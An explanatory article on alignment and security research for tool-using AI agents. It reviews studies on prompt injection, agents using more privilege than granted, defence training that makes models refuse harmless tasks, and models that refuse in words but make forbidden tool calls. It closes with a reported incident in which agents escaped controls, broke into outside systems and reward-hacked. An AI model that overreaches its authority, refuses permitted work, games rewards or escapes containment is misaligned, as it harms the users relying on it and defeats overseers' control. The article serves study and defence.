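# Alignment and security research for AI agents that act on external systems

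## What a tool-using agent is, and what alignment and security mean for it

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that it can take several steps towards a goal. A tool is an interface through which the agent can read or change an external system, meaning any computer, account or service outside the model. Tools can give an agent access to a mailbox, a command line or a payment service, for example. People use agents to write and run code, browse the web, answer mail and keep records. Because this work changes real systems, two research communities study how to keep it safe. Alignment researchers study whether an AI system does what people intend, while security researchers study whether a system's protections hold when somebody attacks it.

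"Agent" has no generally accepted definition. The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes agent systems as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Under both descriptions, an agent is a model plus other components, and much of the research concerns those components.

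### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers using its Claude models, explains how software turns that text into action. The programmer writes a description of each tool, giving its name, purpose and arguments, and a program sends these descriptions to the model with the user's message. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, the program reads the tool's name and arguments from the reply and performs the operation. It then sends the whole conversation back, with the result added at the end, and the model produces its next reply. The program repeats these steps until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

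So the model requests an action and other software carries it out. Before a request is executed, ordinary software can inspect it and reject it. Whatever the agent learns about the outside world reaches the model as text, in the same conversation as the user's instructions. The model receives a tool's description and results, but never its code. The company that built the application doesn't always control the step between request and execution. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, where the cycle of request and result may repeat several times before the customer's program receives anything.

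### An office assistant and a month's invoices

Suppose a small firm has an office assistant of this kind that can use a mailbox, a calendar and a shared drive. On 3 November the office manager asks it to collect October's invoices in one folder. The model requests a search of the mailbox for messages with invoices attached, and the program runs the search and returns a list. The model then makes further requests to open the messages, fetch the attachments, create a folder on the drive and copy each file into it. It may also request the October calendar, find a visit from a heating engineer on the 22nd, and report at the end that it found no invoice from the engineer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent finds mentions of an event in recent emails, summarises them and saves the summary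 to a file.

The manager did not say how to treat an invoice dated 31 October that arrives on 2 November, whether the assistant may write to the heating engineer, or whether it may share the folder with the accountant, who will presumably want it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes the rules the company writes for its models, says that in agentic work the model should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. How far it may go depends on its granted authority, meaning what the user or organisation has allowed it to do in the current task. This is often narrower than what its accounts make possible. The connection that lets the assistant read invoices may also let it send and delete mail, which the manager did not ask it to do.

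### Who controls what

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from December 2023, named three main parties to an agent's operation (the model developer, the system deployer and the user), with third parties around them. The Frontier Model Forum adds the companies that supply tools and those that supply the harness, which is the software that runs the loop and manages the model's prompts and memory. For the invoice task the division looks like this:

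| Party | Who it is in the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Training, and through it the model's general behaviour |
| Deployer | The software company that built and runs the assistant | Standing instructions, the choice of tools, isolation, logs, approval steps |
| Tool provider | The makers of the mail, calendar and drive connections | What each tool can read or change, and what text it returns |
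| User | The office manager | The task, the permissions granted, the answers to approval requests |
| Third parties | Suppliers, the accountant, anyone else who writes in | The content they send, and what their own services accept from an agent |

One company can fill several rows, and two companies can share a row. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant for which OpenAI trained the model and ran the infrastructure, while another company chose the standing instructions and built the interface. Both companies were therefore deployers.

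In the best-known example from Shavit and colleagues, a user outside Japan tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have chosen not to delegate purchasing, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Since each could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, but they don't firmly recommend which one.

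Control over an agent is different from the right to instruct it. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Anthropic uses the word for those whose instructions its model should give weight to (the company itself, the businesses that build on its platform, and their users). It distinguishes them from people whose interests the model should consider but whose instructions don't carry that weight, such as a supplier whose invoice is in the mailbox. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, emails, documents and tool results are not principals either, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. An agent that gives work to sub-agents acts as their principal, and what they send back has no authority over it.

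That is a rule about how the model should behave, and attackers have reason to get round it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. The Frontier Model Forum explains that the attack can work because the system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Once the model has tools, the result may be a forwarded message or a changed record, whereas a chatbot would have produced only a bad answer.

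### What each field takes as its object

"Alignment" has several meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) that alignment is a relation, so a definition has to specify both what is being aligned and what it is being aligned to. They find three main answers in the literature. Some researchers want a model's measurable behaviour to match its developers' intentions. Others hold deployed systems to a wider social standard. A third group wants to ensure that very capable future systems do not pursue goals that lead them to take control from people. These aims can conflict. For instance, training that makes a model more accurate serves the first aim, but people worried about takeover may object to it because it makes the model more capable.

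For the office assistant, the question is whether the system pursues what its principals intend. This is closest to the first meaning, but it includes the intentions of the deployer and the user, and it applies to the assistant as a whole. Alignment research has mostly focused on the model alone. Its standard methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model towards replies that people prefer), adjust the model, and its standard tests score the model's replies to fixed inputs.

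Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding (prompts, memory, tools, interface) and C is the context (the users, the kind of task, the arrangements for oversight). Tests of M alone cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. Their example is a medical assistant that behaves differently in two setups, even though the model's weights are identical. One setup passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the first reply. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything.

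The choice of model also matters. In an experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues with three leading models and four kinds of scaffolding, blinded coders rated 180 transcripts on measures that included how well the reply helped a user check it. One prompt written to encourage this raised one model's rating to the top of the scale but left another's unchanged. The experiment measured replies and did not directly test actions in external systems, but it suggests that safeguards that work with one model need to be tested again with the next.

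*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI security as a system's resilience to intentional attacks, so that it preserves confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with data or operations) and availability (the service keeps running). A security analysis needs an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary could use. The paper uses "AI safety" for concerns about unintended harm, and includes alignment among them. It shows why the distinction affects engineering with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental damage. But a forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key.

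Other security writers define the field less strictly by intent. In the textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?*, Ross Anderson describes the discipline as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance", and says it deals with complete systems. This wider definition suits agents rather well, because an agent might email out the firm's files either because of an attack or because it misread the manager's request.

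*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines an agent's action boundary as the set of interfaces through which its requests reach protected resources, such as those for reading files, running commands, using the network and changing stored data. An authorised user, administrator or application developer sets a policy for what may cross the boundary, and content from outside cannot widen the permissions. The aim is to stop prohibited actions whatever their cause, and a prohibited action that the system blocks in time does not count as a security violation. Security and alignment researchers can therefore judge the same event differently. If the assistant tries to send the shared drive to a stranger and a filter stops it, the protection has worked, but an alignment researcher would still want to know why the model made the request.

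### Three places for safety work

Work on an agent's safety can target the model, the system around it, or the user's approvals and permissions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) divides defences against prompt injection this way, and Christodorescu and colleagues apply the same division to agent security in general.

The developer can train the model to judge better what the manager meant and to rank the manager's instructions above anything in an email. Much of what makes an assistant useful as well as safe has to come from this training, since no filter can identify which attachments are October invoices. But Christodorescu and colleagues note that a model trained never to do something will obey that training only with some probability, which varies with the input and the context. If the model refuses a forbidden request 99 times in 100, an attacker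 can keep trying until it complies.

The deployer can also set limits in the system around the model, such as leaving out the tool that sends mail, restricting writing to a single folder, or running the agent in an isolated environment. These limits apply whatever the model outputs. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues that alignment training produces statistical tendencies that can fail silently, while a permission rule is a formal constraint whose violations can be observed. This distinction is sound, but, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges, enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user wanted. A ban on outgoing mail would stop the assistant from emailing the firm's files to a stranger, but it would not stop the assistant from filling a folder with the wrong invoices.

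Finally, the user can grant access for one task only, ask to confirm sensitive steps and review the record afterwards. The manager might let the assistant read mail freely but insist on approving any change to who can see the folder. The Frontier Model Forum regards confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions as a core safeguard, but worries that people who click through the requests create only an illusion of oversight. This also matters for the argument about formal rules. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* uses the example of a rule that a human must approve shell commands (instructions typed directly to a computer's operating system), and software can guarantee that the approval request appears but not that anyone reads it.

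### Where the agent ends

All of this assumes that one can say what belongs to the agent. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), a report from a workshop convened by Schmidt Sciences, RAND and Palo Alto Networks, defines an agent by what it is made of. Under this definition, which the report calls approximate, an agent is a compound system of connected elements, including at least one foundation language model, that work together towards goals, typically with some autonomy, memory and tools. The report rejects defining agents by what they do, because planning, acting and remembering would also describe a program that has learned to play Atari games, which poses quite different risks. It also rejects definitions by algorithm or by sophistication, because they would go out of date too fast.

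Treating an agent as a set of connected elements lets a security analyst examine each element and connection, swap in a new element without starting again, and reuse what is already known about the ordinary software. For example, engineers have long experience of securing mail connections, which they can apply to the one in the office assistant. But the security of the whole system depends on how the elements work in combination, so the assistant may be insecure even if each element is secure.

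Nichols and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty with their definition is where to draw the line between the agent and its environment. An agent acts on its picture of its surroundings, so anything that distorts that picture alters its decisions. For example, if the assistant keeps notes on the shared drive about which suppliers bill late and rereads them in December, the drive has become part of its memory, not just its environment, and any colleague who can edit the notes can influence what it does. Outsiders can influence it in a similar way if the invitations they send appear in the calendar.

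When a system uses several models, it can be unclear how many agents it contains. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances running on different models. This matters to them because the law has to connect each action to a human principal before it can hold the right person responsible. An analyst has the more modest problem of deciding how much of the environment to include. Nichols and colleagues suggest several nested boundaries, each with its own level of trust. These enclose the sub-agents, then the agents under the user's control, then the picture of the environment, with other people's unknown agents outside them all. For the office assistant, the program that runs the loop would fall well inside, the shared drive somewhere in the middle, and a supplier's automated billing agent outside.

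## Harmful text and harmful actions

Developers have made chatbots safer largely by training them to refuse requests for harmful text, such as instructions for a crime. They now use similar training for agents. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) call this a category error, because an agent can do serious harm without writing anything harmful. They conclude that developers cannot train safe action into a model at all, and that safety has to come from a check outside the model. Their distinction between harmful text and harmful actions is useful, but whether their conclusion follows depends on how agents behave in experiments, including several from Li and Zhao's own group.

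### What makes an action harmful

Li and Zhao define content harm as harm that depends only on the text a model produces. Their examples are toxic language, defamation, leaked secrets and instructions for wrongdoing. Disinformation, they say, does the same harm no matter who asked for it. A developer can therefore collect outputs, label the harmful ones and train a model on the labels. Refusal works against content harm because the model doesn't produce the harmful text.

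Suppose the office assistant requests the deletion of a folder called "Invoices 2019". Reading that request would hurt nobody, but whether carrying it out does harm depends on the assistant's granted authority and on where the instruction came from (its provenance). The deletion is routine if the office manager asked for it, but the instruction is a prompt injection if it came from a sentence in a supplier's email. The request has the same wording in both cases, so a filter that checks only the request cannot distinguish them.

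The boundary between harmful text and harmful actions is less clear than Li and Zhao suggest. They list leaked secrets as a content harm, but whether a salary figure is a leak depends on whether the assistant sends it to a supplier or to the payroll clerk. Similarly, whether a sentence is defamatory depends partly on whether it is true. The harm in text can therefore depend on facts outside it. The harm in actions usually does, and refusal is a much worse remedy there because it cancels the whole action, when the safe course is usually to do the task with less access. Security engineers call this least privilege, the principle that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. If the assistant can find October's invoices by searching one mailbox, giving it access to only that mailbox helps the manager more than having it refuse to read any mail.

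### Three conditions and a worked score

Li and Zhao propose that an agent's action is aligned when it meets three conditions together:

- **Competence:** the action accomplishes what the user wanted.
- **Restraint:** the authority the action uses lies within the authority the user granted. If auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the granted authority, this means auth(a) ⊆ A.
- **Resistance:** the action does not obey a malicious request or an injected instruction.

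They contrast this with a score that gives one point for refusing a malicious request and one point for complying with a harmless request. That score depends only on whether the model refused and how the testers labelled the request. If the assistant searches only the manager's mailbox in one run of the invoice task, as asked, and every mailbox in the firm in another, both runs earn the point because the request is harmless and the assistant complied. More test cases would not help, because the score does not take into account the authority the assistant used.

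In this example with invented numbers, a tester gives the office assistant 100 harmless tasks with no planted instructions. It refuses 5 and completes 95, but in 40 of those 95 it uses wider access than the manager granted. Its refuse-or-comply score is 95, but only 55 tasks meet all three conditions. The developer retrains the model, and the new version refuses more often but rarely exceeds the access it was granted.

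| Invented results for 100 harmless tasks | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5 | 15 |
| Completed within granted authority | 55 | 80 |
| Completed with wider access than granted | 40 | 5 |
| Refuse-or-comply score | 95 | 85 |
| Three-condition score | 55 | 80 |

A developer who looked only at the refuse-or-comply score would keep the first version. The combined score also leaves out information, since a 55 could come from either 45 refusals or 45 cases of overreach, which need different fixes. Li and Zhao therefore recommend reporting the three conditions separately.

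AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, already scores refusal and completed harm separately on the same runs, as Cartagena and Teixeira note in *Mind the GAP* (2026). But neither score shows whether an agent used more access than it needed on a harmless task. To measure that, a tester has to decide in advance how much authority each task needs.

### Agents that use more authority than they need

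*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use more powerful tools than they need. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three can access more data, make more changes or skip safety checks. For a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files. The ordinary tools sometimes return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

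Among eleven models, the rate ranged from below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Six models exceeded 30%. Errors caused much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool at the outset in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. A lost connection is no sign that a task needs administrator rights, so these agents were responding to failure by using more powerful tools that they had no reason to think would help.

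*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, shopping and file tasks. The agents use "skills", written guides that describe a kind of task, the tools it normally takes and what the agent may not do. In one test, the model chose one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. It picked a more powerful skill than necessary, or gave no usable answer, in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases, depending on the model. In a second test, with 1,543 requests, the model received the full document for the right skill and had to choose the tools. Models failed in 45.2% to 66.6% of these cases.

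Models failed to choose the right skill in only 3.3% to 16.7% of cases when the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, but in 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording hinted at a wider scope than the user needed. The requests were vague, as a busy manager's often are, but nobody was attacking the agents.

The scoring in FORTIS is strict, however. The second test counts any tool outside one minimal set as excess authority, even a fairly harmless one, and the prompts never told the models to prefer narrow tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below 10% on ToolPrivBench and 56% on this test. This gap is a reason not to quote a single figure for how often agents overreach.

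Li and Zhao cite the study to show that models err towards more authority and abstain in under 1.5% of cases. In the tool-choice test, only six of the ten models abstained that rarely, and GPT-5.4 gave no usable answer 22.8% of the time. Li and colleagues also have a separate label for answers that used too little authority to finish the task, which they don't count as failures. Subtracting their published rates from 100 puts 17% to 29% of answers in that group. Every model used too much authority more often than too little, but using too little was still quite common.

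### Defence training and harmless tasks

Training models to be more suspicious in response to such risks may make them stop doing useful work. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) measured this effect in models trained with other researchers' methods for resisting prompt injection. Two of those methods, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, train a model to prefer replies that ignore planted instructions. Another, StruQ, trains it to keep instructions and data apart using special markers. Li and Zhao gave the models 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. They added attack-like phrases to about 30% of tool results, but also recorded the first step separately, before the model had seen any tool results.

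| Base model | Defence training | Valid first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The SecAlign models failed at the first step by refusing. When asked to find a quarterly report in a documents folder, one replied that it could not use files, although it had a tool for that. The StruQ models mostly produced malformed tool requests.

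The damage is serious but uneven. Llama 3 with StruQ got its first step wrong in more than three quarters of tasks but usually recovered, completing 80.4% of tasks overall. Meta SecAlign lowered completion by about one percentage point compared with a slightly older base model. In the position paper, Li and Zhao say that defended models fail at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, but that range leaves out Meta SecAlign. All the models in the experiment were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li and Zhao expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test any.

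Li and Zhao also cite *The Autonomy Tax* as evidence that defence training can make a model less safe. On 289 harmful requests written to avoid obvious warning signs, the undefended Llama 3 refused 82.7%, compared with 37.4% after StruQ and 26.7% after SecAlign. Mistral's refusal rate rose slightly with StruQ, from 12.8% to 18.0%. The Llama result does show that safety training can backfire, but it is an odd foundation for the position paper, because Li and Zhao's main complaint is that researchers judge agents by counting refusals, and this result is a count of refusals.

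### Does safe text carry over to tool calls?

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether models that refuse in words also hold back in their actions. They tested six models in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. Most of their scenarios used jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model drop its safety rules. The tools were simulations that returned fake private records. The system prompt (the standing instructions the deployer gives the model) was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. The tests produced 17,420 usable results.

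Every model sometimes refused in its written answer but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, this happened 219 times, in 1% to 7% of jailbreak runs, depending on the model. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused in writing. The scoring uses the model's final message, so in some of these runs the model may have fetched the records first and refused only after seeing them. The user would then see the refusal but not know that the agent had already opened the records.

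Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of jailbreak runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. So Claude's lead came mostly from using tools less, which would count against it on a test of harmless tasks.

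In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the prompt was a manipulation and that it should not go along with it. It then requested four sets of production credentials, on the grounds that the system's access controls would determine whether the user was entitled to them. The controls blocked the requests. Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the scenarios without controls, where the same calls would have gone through.

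A different design holds the prompt constant and changes only whether the model has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) used this design in a simulated bank whose rules capped transfers at $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums to get around the cap. The study tested two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in 1,500 runs of ordinary requests, some of which were ambiguous, urgent or involved awkward arithmetic. Llama never broke the rules in its answers when it had no tools, but with tools it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the type of request. The rate for the plainest requests was 63%.

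The study's abstract reports that both models complied perfectly without tools, but in the results Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of text-only runs. For emergency requests, it broke the rules in 18% of runs both with and without tools. The two settings also aren't fully comparable, because a model without tools can break the rules only by giving bad advice. Still, these problems don't easily explain why a model would correctly state a transfer limit without tools and exceed it with them.

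In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether training on text could change tool use. They gave seven open models harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant web page and a tool for fetching it. When a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. The researchers then trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none containing tool calls. In three models, fetching for harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still fetched pages for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. A fourth model fetched pages less often for harmless requests as well, and the other three largely lost the ability to use the tool properly.

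Refusal training can carry over from text to tool calls, but not reliably. The evidence comes from one training run per model, with a tool that only reads. Counting tool calls also misses harmful answers given without the tool. Mistral 7B fetched the page for 7.8% of harmful requests, but it answered so many of the others from memory that 67.2% of its responses were harmful.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems to carry over less well to restraint in the tasks it accepts. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful tasks, to two small models. One model's harm score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

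### The argument that training cannot make actions safe

The results so far concern existing methods. Li and Zhao make a stronger claim, which is that no method of this kind could work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an action is safe depends on what authority the user granted and on where the controlling instruction came from.
2. The text that the model reads contains neither of these facts.
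3. Training can only teach a model to respond to what it reads.
4. So training can teach a model to react to surface signs of danger, such as alarming words, but cannot teach it to act safely.
5. Safety must therefore come from a check outside the model that does know the granted authority.

The weak step in Li and Zhao's argument is their claim about what the model reads. The other premises are plausible: safety depends on authority and provenance, and a model cannot respond to facts it has no access to. Li and Zhao first argue that granted authority and provenance do not appear in the model's output, which is true of the folder deletion. They then call them "information the model never sees", but information missing from the output can still be in the input. A deployer can list the assistant's permissions in the system prompt. The manager can write, "Collect the invoices, but don't change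 who can see the folder." A tool's description can state how much the tool can alter.

FORTIS, which Li and Zhao cite in support, counts against them on this point. In its second test, every model received a document stating in plain language what the skill allowed and where its limits were. Li and colleagues say that the models had the information they needed to comply but treated the written limits as advice. Yu and colleagues also put their bank rules in the prompt. In both cases, the models failed to act on information they had. Better training might fix that, but it could not make up for missing information.

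The most direct test was *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026), which reran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's reporting manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. In some runs, each tool's description ended with a label giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In others, the system prompt told the model to use the least privilege necessary and to retry failed tools before moving to stronger ones. Some runs had both, and control runs had labels about response times instead.

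With no guidance, Qwen3.5-397B used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 38.4% of scenarios. The rate fell to 19.1% with privilege labels, 9.9% with the instruction and 2.9% with both. Labels about response times did not lower the rate for any model, so the content of the privilege labels must have mattered.

But these figures exclude any use of a powerful tool after the agent has tried every ordinary tool, even though each ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. With labels alone, Qwen3.5-397B often tried all three ordinary tools, got a temporary error from each, and then used the powerful one. It used a powerful tool in 77.2% of scenarios without guidance and in 73.0% with labels. With both the labels and the instruction, this fell to 39.3%, and the share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. For five of the eight models,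 that share stayed below a third even under the best condition. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend making privilege visible as a complement to enforcement.

Training can also help. Yang and colleagues first showed models worked examples of choosing narrow tools, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing a task with ordinary tools and penalized early escalation. Qwen3-8B's over-privileged tool use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, while its scores on general tests hardly changed. The test scenarios were new to the model but came from the same kind of design as the training scenarios, so the gain might be smaller in a real office. Still, the model learned a good deal of restraint, which is hard to reconcile with Li and Zhao's statement that methods of this kind are "structurally incapable" of producing safe action. In their heading for that claim, they write only that safe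 action is "hard to learn", which fits the evidence better.

Provenance is a mixed case. Meta SecAlign gives untrusted text a separate place in the model's input. This requires knowing only which channel the text came through, although Li and Zhao object that somebody must first identify the hostile content. The program that runs the agent's loop can identify the channel because it put the tool results into the conversation. Provenance is less helpful when the manager forwards a supplier's email with the note "please sort this out". Some of the supplier's requests then carry the manager's authority, and no label on the message shows which ones.

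In a case like that, the assistant could ask the user. The experiments on excess authority show little about how well this would work, because they had no user to answer. FORTIS required the name of a skill or a list of tools. In the runs by Parkinson and colleagues, a written reply ended the scenario, so an agent that stopped to ask a question got no credit for completing the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios without guidance. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. Many office managers would prefer such a report to a direct edit of the personnel database.

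The missing information is also a problem for Li and Zhao's remedy. An outside check can compare an action with the granted authority only if someone has specified that authority, and that person could also put it in the prompt. Li and Zhao list this as an open problem, particularly for open-ended tasks. If the manager has never considered whether the assistant may share the folder with the accountant, there is no answer for either the model or the check to look up.

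When the limit is known, a check still works better than a prompt. Even when given both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. This result supports a more modest version of the argument, that training and clear prompts make overreach less common but don't rule it out, so a deployer who can state a limit has good reason to enforce it outside the model as well. It doesn't support Li and Zhao's further suggestion that developers could then remove the defences inside the model, because a permitted action can still be the wrong one.

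## Manipulated agents, mistaken agents and misaligned agents

If the office assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the right fix depends on the cause, because a measure that works against one cause may do nothing against another. An outsider may have manipulated the agent, the agent may have made a mistake, or the instruction may have been ambiguous. The agent may also have a misaligned objective, so that its behaviour serves some end other than what its principals want.

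### One wrongly sent file

Suppose an agent emails the firm's list of October payments, which includes every supplier's prices and bank details, to the heating engineer's office. The log would show the same request, with the engineer's address and the list attached, whether the agent was manipulated, mistaken or misaligned.

| Cause | What happened | Remedy that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | An email that seemed to come from the engineer contained planted instructions to send the list | Limits on what the assistant may send after reading outside content |
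| Plain error | The manager wanted the list to go to the accountant and a reminder to go to the engineer, and the assistant swapped the attachments | A more accurate model, a check of each message against the request, a delay that allows recall |
| Ambiguous instruction | The manager wrote "send Karen the October list", and both the accountant's office and the engineer's have a Karen | A question to the manager before sending |
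| Misaligned objective | The engineer's office needed details of an earlier payment before it could issue the missing invoice. The manager had forbidden sharing the list, but training had rewarded the assistant for complete folders, so it sent the whole list | Different rewards in training, and tests in which a rule stands in the way of finishing the task |

A more accurate model would swap fewer attachments, but it couldn't work out which Karen the manager meant if nothing in the mailbox indicated which one. A clearer instruction would fix that case but not the last one, where the assistant disobeyed a clear instruction. A rule that the payment list never leaves the firm would stop all four messages. It would also keep the list from the accountant, who was supposed to get it in the second case, so somebody would have to write the rule more carefully.

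Manipulation and a misaligned objective can be hard to tell apart afterwards. In both of these cases, the assistant sent the list after receiving an email from the engineer's office, and probably would not have sent it otherwise. The difference would show only over many tasks, because an assistant with the misaligned objective would also break other rules that kept it from completing a folder, even when no email prompted it to.

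### Wrong tool, wrong parameters, unjustified interpretation

Some researchers use "misalignment" for the two middle rows of the table. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, apply the word to agents that misunderstand a user or make unjustified assumptions, and they explicitly set malicious behaviour aside. They distinguish three kinds of misaligned tool call:

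- **Wrong tool:** a user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and it calls the tool that sends him money.
- **Wrong parameters:** the agent picks the right payment tool but enters $300 when the user said $30.
- **Unjustified interpretation:** a user tells the agent to "handle" a payment request, and it pays, although the user might have wanted to decline.

Their test for all three is whether the call can be traced to what the agent was given, namely the user's request, the tools' documentation and the results of earlier calls. The tool must serve a step that helps with the request. Each parameter value must follow from the evidence, except for values that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. Finally, no call with a different tool or different parameters may be equally well supported, because the agent must then have guessed.

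The swapped attachment is a case of wrong parameters, and the message to the wrong Karen is an unjustified interpretation, since the evidence supported messaging the other Karen just as well. The scheme is less informative about the other two causes. Earlier tool results count as evidence, so an address from a planted email could look traceable. The check also starts from the agent's own plan, and She and colleagues acknowledge that if the plan has already departed from the user's request, an action can be locally justified and still be wrong.

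They built the test into a program, ProvenanceGuard, which uses a language model to check each condition before a call that would change an external system. They tried it with eleven models and compared it with asking the same model directly whether the call was misaligned. On 148 misaligned runs, most of which began with an underspecified request, the direct question missed 44.3% and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. On 62 faulty runs from a set of office tasks, the direct question missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%, though with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the direct question missed fewer than ProvenanceGuard did. Breaking the question into parts seems to help most when the request is ambiguous.

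ProvenanceGuard interrupts some runs unnecessarily. It stopped 14.5% of runs that human annotators had judged to be aligned, compared with 10.9% for the direct question, but there were only 34 such runs, too few to establish a difference. On 326 office runs that did what the benchmark expected, it intervened in 13.0%, compared with 31.2% for the direct question. Some of those interventions may have been right, because an agent can complete a task by correctly guessing what the user meant. The runs were also short, averaging about two steps.

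### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part, and describes agents that joined although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. No outsider had manipulated these agents, and an ambiguous instruction explains little of what they did.

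OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. One is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer as proof, but many agents looked for solutions elsewhere. OpenAI traced this behaviour to training. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and complex cheating had become more common over one of the training runs that produced it. Training had also rewarded some of the cheating. For example, one agent that was supposed to recreate a program by observing its behaviour obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that cheating is hard to distinguish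 from legitimate problem-solving in training, because an unexpected shortcut is often what a user wants.

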